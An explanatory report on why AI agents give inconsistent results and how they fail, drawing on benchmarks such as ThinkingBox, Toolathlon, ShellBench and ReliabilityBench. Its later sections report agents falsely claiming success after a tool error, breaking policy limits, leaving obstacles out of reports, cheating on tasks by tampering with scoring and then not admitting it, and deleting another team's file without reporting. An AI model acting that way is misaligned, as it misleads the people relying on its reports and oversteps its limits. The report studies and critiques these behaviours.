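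The evidence that agents recover from mistakes is mostly indirect. On Toolathlon, models that made more failed tool calls were not significantly less successful overall, so agents must often recover from failed calls. The reasoning models in the addition experiment weren't misled by earlier wrong answers. Neither result shows how often agents fix a mistake that produces no error message, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

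Small errors that add up and large differences in task difficulty together explain most of these results. Self-conditioning is well established for models that answer without reasoning, but much less so for the agents that businesses are likely to use today.

Whether splitting a long job into short ones helps depends on why agents fail more on long tasks. Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting, and estimate that it could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% towards the 92.9% it achieves on short ones. But if a job is split into four short tasks that must all succeed, the chance of success is 0.929⁴, or about 74%, which is lower than the original 79.8%. Splitting helps if someone checks each part and repeats the ones that failed, or if a fresh start keeps earlier mistakes out of the agent's context.

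## Why does the same agent succeed on one run and fail on the next?

Agents often get mixed results when they repeat a task. Task length helps explain why agents fail, but it can't explain this variation because it stays the same from run to run. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling), an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted each of 107 tasks three times under identical conditions. It solved 14 every time, 33 once or twice, and 60 never. Of the 34 hardest tasks, it solved 11 at least once but only one every time.

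### Four sources of variation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, illustrate this with invented scores for four actions that a customer-service agent might take next. For simplicity, they treat each action as one token. The last row of the table follows from their probabilities.

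| Next action | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Pass the case to a person | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask the customer a question | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |
| Chance that two runs choose differently | 24% | 53% | 68% |

Each of an agent's choices may be highly predictable, but the agent has to make many of them. If two runs had a 95% chance of making the same choice at each step, only about 36% of such pairs would still match after 20 steps. Once two runs differ, the model has a different context for every later step.

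Repeated runs often differ even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the token with the highest score. This happens because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) uses 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 as an example. In BF16, a 16-bit number format, adding them in that order gives about 0.2002, while adding 0.1 and 0.2 first gives about 0.2012. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks.

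AI companies process requests from several users in batches. Batch sizes vary with demand, and this changes the order in which the software adds numbers. In a blog post, Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, who consider this the main reason that AI services give varying answers at temperature zero. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the same prompt can produce different tokens when processed alone than when processed in a batch.

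Engineers can prevent this by making the calculation independent of the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repeatability a tractable engineering problem, although the fix reduces how many requests a server can handle. Random draws can be repeatable too, because software usually takes them from a sequence that depends only on a starting number, called the seed.

The simulated user also varies between runs. For example, it might give the order number unprompted in one run and wait for the agent to ask in the next.

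Live tools and websites can also change between runs. A flight may sell out, or a database may time out. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed doesn't prevent this. But results can vary widely even when the environment stays the same. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where agents use business software, the testers reset every application to the same state before each run, yet one agent's scores on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1.

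### One different phrase

Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero did not make coding agents more consistent. The spread of an agent's scores over ten runs was at least as large as at the usual settings. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, also did much worse, solving only 20.4% of the problems at zero compared with 31.4% at a temperature of 1.

The researchers also looked for the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. With DeepSWE-preview, this was typically the 5th token at the usual temperature and the 56th at temperature zero, both within about the first 1% of the trajectory.

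In one example, Qwen3-32B tried twice, at temperature zero, to change how Django, a web framework, splits long lists into pages. Its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The model hadn't called any tools yet, so the difference can't have come from the environment. The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

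The change of phrase may have led to the opposite outcomes, as Bjarnason and colleagues conclude, but the agent in the failed run found the right file and could still have succeeded if it had put the code in the right place. Nearly all pairs of runs differ early, including pairs in which both succeed, so an early difference doesn't show that the outcome was already decided.

### The same tools with different arguments

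Yagubyan compared runs by their tool calls instead of their tokens. Each of six models, from GPT-4o mini to Claude Sonnet 4, attempted each of 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1, producing 1,140 trajectories. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

Yagubyan found that agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order from run to run, but varied more in the arguments, such as search terms and the wording of emails. Yagubyan compared the order of tools in two runs by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, as Rabanser and colleagues do. The average similarity was 0.87. Yagubyan compared arguments by matching the calls by position and dividing the number of argument values that both calls shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.69.

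Some of this gap arises because Yagubyan matched calls by position. Suppose two runs make the same four calls, but one makes an extra call first. The sequences differ by one edit out of five steps, so their similarity is 0.8. But the extra call shifts the four shared calls out of position, so the argument score is 0 even though their arguments are identical.

Vague requests made agents less consistent. On four vague tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the argument score averaged 0.52, compared with 0.72 on the others. Yagubyan recommends making requests clearer before switching models. This is sensible, but four tasks are too few to show that clearer requests generally help more than a different model.

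When two runs differed in their tool calls, the first difference came within the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan suggests that monitoring software could check just those two steps. But even the hard tasks took an average of only three calls, so the first two steps made up most of the run. The result is weak evidence of where runs would first differ in a task with 20 or 30 calls.

Agents were right more often where they used tools consistently. Yagubyan found that 90.2% of runs were correct in the more consistent half of model and task combinations, compared with 61.2% in the other half. A difficult task could make an agent both less consistent and less accurate, so this doesn't mean that varying the order of tools causes failure. The scoring also required certain tools, so a run that left one out failed automatically.

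Yagubyan calls variation in arguments benign because its correlation with correctness was only 0.12 and not significant, compared with 0.32 for variation in the order of tools. But the reported p-values imply a sample of only about 75 combinations, so the true correlation for arguments could plausibly be from −0.11 to 0.34. The effect of changing an argument also depends on the change. Two different search terms may find the same email, but refunding $62 instead of $14 is a serious mistake.

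### Drifting from the usual tools

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) reanalysed about 7,000 trajectories from Toolathlon, in which 22 models attempted 108 longer tasks three times each. Of the 2,286 model–task pairs with three complete runs, 12.5% always succeeded, 65.0% always failed, and 22.5% had mixed outcomes. Among the pairs with at least one success, 64% also had at least one failure.

Lee wanted to know what separated the successful and failed runs in the mixed pairs. For each task, Lee identified the tools that appeared in more than half of all successful runs. This is the consensus tool set, C. If T is the set of tools that a particular run used, its overlap with the consensus is

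overlap = |T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|

or the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either. Suppose the consensus set for the mug refund is `find_order`, `get_policy` and `issue_refund`. A run that uses exactly these tools has an overlap of 1. A run that skips `get_policy` and uses `search_products` instead shares two tools out of four, for an overlap of 0.5. When Lee calculated a model's overlap, the consensus came only from models of other families, so that a model's own habits couldn't inflate its score.

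Across 488 model-task pairs with both successful and failed runs, the successful runs' overlap with the consensus was on average 0.060 higher (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Lee estimates that it corresponds to a 5.3-percentage-point difference in the chance of success. In about 40% of the pairs, the successful runs were no closer to the consensus than the failed ones.

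In an extreme example, the consensus tools were those for fetching data, writing a file and reporting that the task was done. One run of the model GLM-4.6 finished in six steps. Another began with the same five steps but then fetched a web page, made 32 more calls outside the consensus set and never wrote the file.

Lee also measured the gap partway through the runs, using 454 of the pairs:

| Share of the run completed | Successful runs' lead in overlap |
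|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 |
| 25% | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.012 |
| 75% | 0.015 |
| 100% | 0.039 |

The gap becomes statistically significant only at 75%, and barely. The first tool didn't predict success either. Runs whose first tool was less common among the model's runs on that task succeeded 51.3% of the time, close to the 49.4% for all runs on tasks with mixed outcomes. Runs can therefore differ from the start without those early differences determining whether they succeed.

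The table looks more like a late jump than the gradual drift Lee describes. The gap barely changes between 25% and 75% of the run, and more than half of it appears in the last quarter. Some of that jump may result from failure. Successful runs finish the job, so the consensus set includes the tool that writes the final file. An agent that gives up before writing the file will have a lower overlap with that set, whatever made it give up.

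As further evidence of drift, Lee reports that after a call outside the consensus set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too, from a baseline of 18.1%. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in long sums, but it could have a simpler explanation. An agent that opens a spreadsheet with an unusual tool will probably use the same tool to read the next sheet. Agents in this dataset also retried the same tool after about 47% of errors. The effect was only a little stronger in failed runs (24.7 points) than in successful ones (20.7 points), so unusual calls often occur in groups even when the agent completes the task.

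### Does drift cause failure?

Lee argues that drift causes failures. Each comparison is between runs of the same model on the same task, so differences in model ability or task difficulty can't explain why some succeed and others fail. Lee assumes that the remaining differences between runs come from random sampling, which can't favour runs that were going to succeed anyway.

Even if that is true, a random choice can change several things about a run at once. An agent might misread a file, and the misreading could lead to both unusual tool calls and a wrong answer. The unusual calls might even be attempts to recover from the misreading. A service timeout in only one of the three runs could have the same effect. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved feature of a run could cause both the drift and the failure.

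Lee suggests testing whether drift causes failures by copying a run when drift appears, steering one copy back towards the usual tools, and leaving the other alone. If the steered copies succeeded more often, that would be strong evidence that it does. Without such a test, unusual tool use is at most a warning sign, and many failures would occur without it. For example, in Toolathlon's homework task, an agent that grades an outdated file uses the same tools as one that grades the latest version.

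### Are smaller models more consistent?

Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models they tested. Agents tended to use a similar mix of actions on each run, but in varying order. This is partly because order is a stricter test, since two runs can match in order only if they also match in mix.

The agents' use of time, money and tool calls also varied between runs, especially on GAIA's open-ended questions. It generally became less predictable as the questions got harder. Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions on the harder questions.

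Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary on the study's website, attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Two other explanations are also possible. An agent that nearly always fails is very consistent by this measure, as the least accurate agent on GAIA showed. The reasoning models, which include many of the strongest, may also have varied more because they didn't run at temperature zero.

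Measures that count only successes give different results. On Toolathlon, Lee reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 57.4% of the tasks at least once and 30.6% on every run. The much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 7.6% at least once and none on every run. A business choosing an agent would care more about these success rates than about whether the weaker agent fails consistently.

### Will better models make reliability redundant?

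Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that reliability doesn't need separate study because sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting full confidence. The researchers compare this to fairness in classification, where a classifier that makes no mistakes can't make more mistakes about one group than another.

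They reply that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy. Today's agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests as agents improve. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate agents can differ in how predictably they fail, and developers can more easily find the cause of a failure that always occurs on the same tasks.

Current agents with similar accuracy can differ in how consistently they solve the same task. On ThinkingBox, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy, but Claude Opus 5 solved nearly twice as many tasks in every one of 20 runs. This difference could matter even at 99% accuracy. An agent that always fails the same 1% of tasks and always solves the rest has a pass^20 (the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs) of 99%, while one with a 1% chance of failing any task on each run has a pass^20 of only about 82%.

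Mixed results may occur mainly on tasks at the edge of an agent's ability. As models improve, they may solve these tasks every time and become inconsistent on harder ones instead. An agent that handles a shop's refunds would then become more reliable without any special effort, as long as the refund tasks didn't get harder. Lee writes that greater capability alone can't make agents reliable, but Claude Opus 4.5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash suggests that it helps a good deal.

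Rabanser and colleagues' results on GAIA suggest the opposite, since some newer models were more accurate but no more reliable overall. But their overall reliability score doesn't measure consistency alone. To settle the question, researchers would need to run the same tasks on several generations of models and count how many change from sometimes solved to always solved. They would also have to separate the effects of greater ability and of training aimed at consistency, which is difficult because AI companies rarely publish enough about their training.

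### When does a different route matter?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that even when the outcome is right, varying steps make an agent's work harder to audit and varying costs make it harder to budget for. But they also note that trying different approaches can help an agent get around obstacles or find a faster solution, and that a brainstorming tool should give varied answers.

In the mug example, the agent can read the refund policy before or after it looks up the order, because neither call changes anything, but it must ask for the customer's consent before paying the refund. A metric that treats every swap of two steps as equally important will penalise harmless variation in the lookups. A metric that compares only tool calls will miss whether the agent asked for consent, because it does that in a message to the customer. An agent could skip that message in half of its runs and still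 appear perfectly consistent.

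## What goes wrong inside a failed run?

Two agents with the same pass rate can fail in different ways. One might stop and report an error, while the other changes the wrong record and reports success. *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the paper behind ThinkingBox, prints several failed runs step by step, and they show that a failed run often contains more than one mistake.

In one of them, an employee of the fictional bank asked for help upgrading his access to a program called the Admin Panel.

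1. The agent searched the bank's policy. It had to check the employee's current access and treat a change of level as a new request.
2. It asked for his email address, his current access level and a reason. He replied that he had read-only access and had recently become a team lead.
3. It looked up his employee record, which confirmed his role.
4. It looked up his access, which was indeed read-only.
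5. It called the tool that grants access and asked for permission to edit data other than customers' personal details. The tool returned an error because the employee already had access to the Admin Panel.
6. It told him that it had updated his access, and ended the conversation.

The agent should have removed the read-only access, granted the new level, checked that the change had worked and recorded it in a support ticket. But the employee still had read-only access, and there was no ticket. The agent had failed to recover from an error, left out a required action and falsely reported success.

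### Four labels for failed runs

ThinkingBox sorted failed runs with a program that checks for four signs in a fixed order and labels each run by the first one that applies. The table gives the average share of each label across the 14 models it tested without extra training.

| Order | Label | What the program looks for | Share of failures | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool usage | A tool error, refused action or failed search from which the agent didn't recover | 79.9% | 62.5–97.0% |
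| 2 | No state-changing action | A required change that the agent never attempted | 2.9% | 0.8–8.6% |
| 3 | Incomplete user resolution | An unfinished or contradictory reply, or a missing confirmation | 7.0% | 0.2–24.7% |
| 4 | Wrong state update | A change that went through but left the records wrong | 10.3% | 1.9–27.8% |

The first label is very broad, covering badly formed calls, sensible calls that the system refused, searches that found nothing, and agents that carried on as if a failed call had worked. The Admin Panel run gets this label, and its missing ticket and false report don't count separately.

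These labels describe symptoms rather than causes, and their shares depend heavily on the order of the checks. In 99% of the almost 80,000 failed runs the team reviewed, the final database didn't match the correct one. If the program had checked for wrong records first, it would have labeled nearly every failure a wrong state update. The 10.3% in the table covers only the failures left over after the other three checks.

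Tool trouble also may not be the reason a run failed. Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.7 tool errors per run across all its runs, a third of which failed. Its successful runs probably contain many of these errors, because if all of them were in failed runs, each failed run would contain an average of about five. In about two thirds of all failed runs, the last tool call returned no error message. So in many runs with the first label, the trouble must have come earlier or been a search that found nothing, and the agent may have gone wrong later for an unrelated reason.

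A label can even describe something that had no effect on the result. In one run, a customer whose $745 mixer was stuck in transit demanded a refund or a discount. The agent explained that she didn't qualify for compensation, opened a ticket and marked it as solved. Its last message was only "In the meantime?", so the program labelled the run an incomplete resolution. But the reply doesn't count toward the grade in any of the shop's tasks. The run failed because the agent should have kept the ticket on hold until the carrier had dealt with the parcel.

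The shares are also percentages of failures, not of all runs. Failures with tool trouble make up about 32% of Claude Opus 5's runs and 54% of those of o3-pro, an older OpenAI model. Tool trouble is still a larger share of Claude Opus 5's failures (96.4%, compared with 67.4% for o3-pro) because the newer model rarely makes wrong changes in runs that otherwise go smoothly. These wrong state updates make up less than 1% of its runs, compared with about 22% of o3-pro's.

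### Wrong values and wrong records

The database comparison is better evidence of what agents did to the records. In 78% of the failed runs, at least one record contained a wrong value. In 43%, the agent caused an extra change, such as a duplicate record or an edit to an unrelated one. In 25%, an expected change was missing. These shares add up to more than 100% because one run can have several faults.

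In the mug example, a $62 refund would be a wrong value and a second $14 refund would be an extra change. Both are harder for a business to deal with than a refund that never went out, because the customer is likely to complain about a missing refund but may not mention an excess one.

A count of wrong values doesn't show how many separate mistakes an agent made. One forgotten ticket update, for example, can leave both a wrong status and an old timestamp. The count also doesn't show where a wrong value came from. The agent may have chosen the wrong tool, copied a number from the wrong document or misunderstood the request.

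ShellBench gives clearer examples of wrong arguments because it grades specific mistakes. In a freight-charge task, Koc and colleagues found that 214 of 531 runs (40%) recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. An agent could do this by adding June's charges to a payment for May. In a travel task, the agent had to name Meera Shah as the contact for a change to a client call and avoid sending the details to Meera Iyer. The judge failed 63 of 531 runs (12%) on this point, though some of those answers may have named neither person.

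### A rule broken without an error

An agent can also break a rule even when it has all the facts it needs. In another ThinkingBox run, a customer of the fictional car insurer was seven days late with a $210 payment and asked for an extension. The insurer allows customers at her level two such arrangements in 12 months.

The agent's tool calls all succeeded. It confirmed her identity and looked up her payment history, which showed two arrangements. It opened a ticket noting that she had had two arrangements in the past year. Then it granted a third, marked the ticket as solved and told her that her account now showed three.

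The agent clearly had the number in its context, since it copied it into the ticket. The insurer's policy is long, and the visible steps don't include a search for the limit. The agent may have misremembered the limit, or it may never have compared the two numbers. In the Admin Panel run, an error message gave the agent a chance to notice its mistake, but nothing in this run did.

Wrong state updates make up 29.9% of failures at the insurer, compared with 9.8% at the shop and 3.5% at the hotel company. This fits the earlier suggestion that models have less knowledge of how insurers work, although that category also includes mistakes that break no rule. Nobody has counted broken rules separately in these runs. On ShellBench, about a tenth of the runs that met every correctness criterion still failed a safety criterion.

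### Actions that never happen

An agent sometimes gathers everything it needs and then changes nothing. In the run about the missing parcel, the customer was satisfied, but the agent hadn't put the ticket on hold. It had found the ticket despite a failed first search. It searched by the customer's email address and got no results, because the system files tickets under a numeric customer ID, so it searched again with the right ID.

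The customer had asked for an "update" on the ticket, meaning news about it. The instruction to put the ticket on hold came from the shop's policy. An agent that focuses on the customer's question can easily miss a duty the customer never mentions.

Only 2.9% of failures are labeled as cases where the agent made no changes, but an expected change was missing in 25%. Agents therefore seem to forget one of several changes much more often than they make none. In the Admin Panel run, a typical example, the agent tried to change the access but never opened a ticket.

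Agents may also stop before they have finished. Incomplete resolutions make up 24.7% of failures for DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 0.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ShellBench, 711 of the 53,100 runs (1.3%) failed every criterion of their task, and Koc and colleagues count these as runs that left no files. About 70% of them came from four of the 59 combinations of model and harness. Meta's Muse Wonder Full left no files in 18.9% of its runs in the Claude Code harness, but in no more than 0.4% in any other harness. Such a large difference suggests that the model and the harness didn't work well together, not that the model tends to give up.

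### Information found and then left out

ShellBench's best-known result about the causes of failure comes from a press article by Rubio-Licht, which reports that 51% of failures involved omitted information and that the agent had already collected that information in 87% of those cases. The paper by Koc and colleagues contains neither figure. Koc's announcement gives 87 as the number of criteria that check whether an answer names its sources, which may be where the 87% came from. The article also misreported the results of repeated runs, so neither percentage is reliable enough to use.

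The paper's data show that omission is common. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria about naming sources, the average pass rate of the 12 models rose from 44.3% to 55.7%. About a fifth of all failed runs had therefore failed only because the answer didn't name the required files. The share of failed runs with an omission of any kind is at least this high, because an answer can also fail other criteria by leaving something out. In one task, the agent had to make sure someone would collect a child from school between 3:45 and 4:10 pm. The judge failed 422 of 531 runs (79%) on this criterion, which an answer fails if it doesn't mention the pickup.

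It is harder to tell how often the agent had found the information before leaving it out. In the dinner task, agents chose the right restaurant in nearly all runs, so most had probably read the files they then failed to name. In the school task, an agent might never have opened the calendar, or might have read and ignored it.

Koc describes finding information and keeping it through to the final answer as different capabilities, but a model that omits something may have both. GPT-6.1 Sol attempted the dinner task nine times in each harness. Eight attempts in Codex failed only because they didn't name the sources, compared with one in OpenClaw. The model can evidently name its sources, and each harness's instructions or tools probably affected whether it did. Nine attempts at one task are too few to show how much the harness matters in general.

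### Losing track over several messages

In ShellBench, the user makes the whole request at once, but customers often give details one at a time. This alone can make a model less reliable. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving 15 models the same tasks both all at once and one detail at a time.

The researchers took requests from existing tests of six kinds of writing and programming, such as writing a Python function or a database query, and split each one into pieces. One example is a math problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, while two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be until the boy is ready for a snowball fight. The hourly rate, the target and the melting follow in later messages. A model that calculates an answer before the message about melting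 will give three hours, and must then correct this to five.

GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the request per message. A program checked every answer the tested model attempted, and the conversation ended when an answer was correct or the pieces ran out. The tested model could therefore make several attempts, but it had only one when it received the whole request at once.

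Despite this advantage, the average score fell from 90% with the full request to 65% with the split one. The abstract gives the average drop as 39%, but a fall from 90% to 65% is a relative drop of 28%, so the two figures probably come from different ways of averaging the results. Scores fell for every model, and even in conversations with only two user messages. Mistakes by the simulated user or the grading program can't explain a drop this large, because they put the model at a disadvantage in less than 2% of the conversations that the researchers checked by hand.

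Laban and colleagues then repeated the conversations to measure ability and reliability separately. They measured ability by how well a model did in its best conversations on a task, and unreliability by the gap between its best and worst conversations. Splitting the request reduced ability only a little but made the models much less reliable.

The researchers give four reasons. The models wrote overly long replies, offered a complete answer too early, guessed at details the user hadn't given yet, and relied too much on their own earlier answers. This overreliance resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in long sums. Reasoning removed that effect in their experiment, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, still did worse in this study when the request came in pieces.

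Guessing too early is probably more harmful for an agent than for the models in this experiment. A wrong answer about snowballs does no harm if the model corrects it later, but an agent that guesses which item a customer wants to return may already have issued the refund when the customer names a different one.

The size of the effect in agents is uncertain. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may lose less. ThinkingBox also uses a simulated user who holds back details until the agent asks, but it didn't repeat the tasks with all the details in the first message. The closest comparison is from τ²-Bench, where agents did better at phone repairs when they worked without the customer, but in that setup they also operated the phone themselves.

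### Reporting success that didn't happen

In 85% of ThinkingBox's failed runs, the agent's last reply marked the conversation as done and asked no further question. These replies weren't necessarily false, because the agent may have honestly told the customer that it couldn't help, or accurately described a change it shouldn't have made, as it did with the third payment arrangement.

The Admin Panel run is among the about 14% of failed runs in which the agent had tried to change a record, the last tool call returned an error, and the agent still ended the conversation normally. This isn't the rate of false reports, because some of these agents may have reported the error and false reports can also occur in runs that pass.

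Newer models aren't necessarily better at reporting problems. When OpenAI announced its GPT-6.2 models in November 2026, it said that in two tests they failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. A user who doesn't know a file was missing has no reason to distrust the result.

Some agents also don't admit what they did when asked. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). An agent's own account of its work is therefore poor evidence of whether it followed the rules.

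### Inability or cheating?

Cheating can make an agent look more reliable than it is, because one that cheats may pass a test without doing the task, while one that can't do the task usually fails. Cheating could inflate METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way.

The security company Gray Swan measures cheating directly in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

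Cheating rates range from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models that cheated least all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Rates can differ greatly within a company, since another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in only 8.0% of runs. With only 25 scenarios, small differences between models mean little, but chance can't explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates.

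Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that cheating on such tasks is a warning about higher-stakes settings. This is plausible, but the cheating rates don't test it. They also don't show how often an agent would cheat in a particular shop, where it may have fewer opportunities.

Faisal explains that the test counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating. An agent may tamper with the scoring, reach its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or overstep a limit. Only the first is always an attempt to game the check. In one scenario, the agent had to free up storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. This was a forbidden shortcut if the agent knew the file was in use, but if it didn't check, it was a careless mistake much like the wrong updates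 in ThinkingBox.

The false report in the Admin Panel run probably wasn't an attempt to game the test. ThinkingBox hides the expected database from the agent, and a false message to the employee couldn't create the missing access record or ticket. The agent received an error that the employee already had access, and may have misread it as confirmation that he had what he wanted. It may also have learned in training to end conversations with good news.

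A tester could separate the two explanations by removing the shortcut and rerunning the task to see whether the agent can do the work properly. If it can't, the shortcut was hiding that it couldn't. Neither Gray Swan's rates nor ThinkingBox's labels include this comparison. A low cheating rate also doesn't guarantee honest reports. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models, but it belongs to the family that OpenAI found more likely to leave obstacles out of its reports.

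## How do agents cope with rewording, tool faults and their own uncertainty?

Most of the tests so far gave the agent a carefully written request and working tools, and nobody asked it whether it trusted its own result. Rabanser and colleagues reworded the requests, introduced tool faults and asked 15 agents how confident they were in their results. The agents coped well with faulty tools and unfamiliar data formats but less well with reworded requests, and they were often poor at judging which of their own runs had failed.

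### The same request in other words

The rewording test replaced each request with the kind of message a hurried user might type. On GAIA's research questions, the median agent kept 82% of its accuracy, and 11 of the 15 lost more than a tenth. Losses were much smaller in the other two robustness tests, according to Princeton's table of GAIA results. When 20% of tool calls had injected faults, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy, and all 15 kept at least 91% when data formats were changed.

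The table below gives the share of their accuracy that five models kept in each test, on GAIA and on the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The Gemini scores come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Provider* page, and GPT-5.5's airline scores come from the leaderboard's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | Rewording, GAIA | Rewording, airline | Faults, GAIA | Faults, airline | Formats, GAIA | Formats, airline |
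|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 83% | 97% | 78% | 96% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 79% | 95% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 84% | 99% | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 92% |

Newer models mostly handle rewording better. On GAIA, Google's Flash model went from 69% in version 2.5 to 88% in version 3.5. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 kept all of its accuracy, while its predecessor kept 87%, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The airline scores are rough because they come from only 26 tasks. Under tool faults, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 78% of its accuracy on those tasks but 100% on the full set of 50 that includes them.

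Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents tolerate technical failures but do worse when a task is reworded. They suggest that a slight misreading does little damage on airline tasks, where an agent has few valid sequences of tool calls to choose from, but that on GAIA it can lead to a different web search and an error that grows. The scores in the table only partly fit this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 dropped more on GAIA, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro dropped slightly more on the airline tasks.

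Some rewordings may also have changed the question. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve all the information, but the only content check they describe removed versions shorter than ten characters. In their example, one rewording of a question about a population replaces "the most recent census data available" with "recent census data". An agent that used the second most recent census would answer the reworded question correctly and still fail. GAIA also requires an exact match, so a run could fail just because the rewording left out a detail about the answer's format.

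The format test gives this explanation some support. On GAIA, it altered both the question and the tools' output, for example by putting text in lower case, writing dates out in words and adding "please" and "thank you". Agents lost little accuracy, so changes in format alone seem fairly harmless, and the losses from rewording may come more from missing or rearranged details.

### How hard was the fault test?

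The high scores for faults overstate how well agents handle them, because automatic retries meant that only about 2% of calls would have reached the agent as failures. The chance of at least one such failure is about 10% in a run of five calls and 35% in a run of 20. An agent that gave up at the first failure would still keep about 90% of its accuracy on five-call tasks but only 65% on 20-call tasks, so a high score on long tasks does show that an agent can carry on after an error.

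Nine in ten of the faults were timeouts, server errors, refused connections or rate limits. An agent can easily recognise these and try again. Only about one call in 500 would have returned incomplete, malformed or empty data, so this test hardly covers such faults. If `find_order` returned half of a customer's orders without an error message, for example, an agent might conclude that the others didn't exist. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the disruptions that agents meet in real use.

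*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) passed tool faults straight to the agent, which had to decide whether to try again. Agents built on the basic ReAct loop recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%). Agents using Reflexion, a method in which the model reflects on its failures and revises its approach, recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). Explicit reflection therefore did not guarantee that an agent would repeat a failed call.

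### Rewording and faults together

ReliabilityBench varies repetition, rewording and faults in one experiment. Gupta writes the result as

R(k, ε, λ)

which is the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of k runs when the rewording has strength ε and the faults have strength λ. This "reliability surface" could reveal whether an agent that handles rewording and faults separately fails when it meets both at once.

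The experiment used 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each attempted every task twice per condition, in both kinds of agent, at three levels of rewording, with and without faults. That makes 960 runs, and another 320 compared types of fault.

Light rewording used synonyms, other date formats and a new order of details. Medium rewording added paraphrases, irrelevant information and corrections partway through. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with medium rewording. GPT-4o succeeded in 88.8% with medium rewording. Success rates fell most between the original wording and light rewording, which suggests that wording can matter even without irrelevant information or corrections.

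Gupta agrees with Rabanser and colleagues that rewording lowers success rates, but disagrees that it does more harm than faults. Gupta concludes that faults reduce performance more steeply, by 7.5% for the ReAct agents and 10.0% for the Reflexion agents. Other results in the paper suggest the opposite. In 160 runs with the original wording, half of which included faults, Gemini 2.0 Flash failed only 5 times. Faults alone can therefore have caused failures in at most 5 of 80 runs, or about 6%. With medium rewording, it failed in 19 of 160 runs, or about 12%. The experiment therefore doesn't show which problem is worse.

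When Gupta combined medium rewording with faults, the success rate fell to 84.0%. It is hard to tell whether the two problems make each other worse, because Gupta labels 84.0% as the share of tasks solved in both runs but compares it with 96.9%, which elsewhere in the paper is the share of single runs that succeed.

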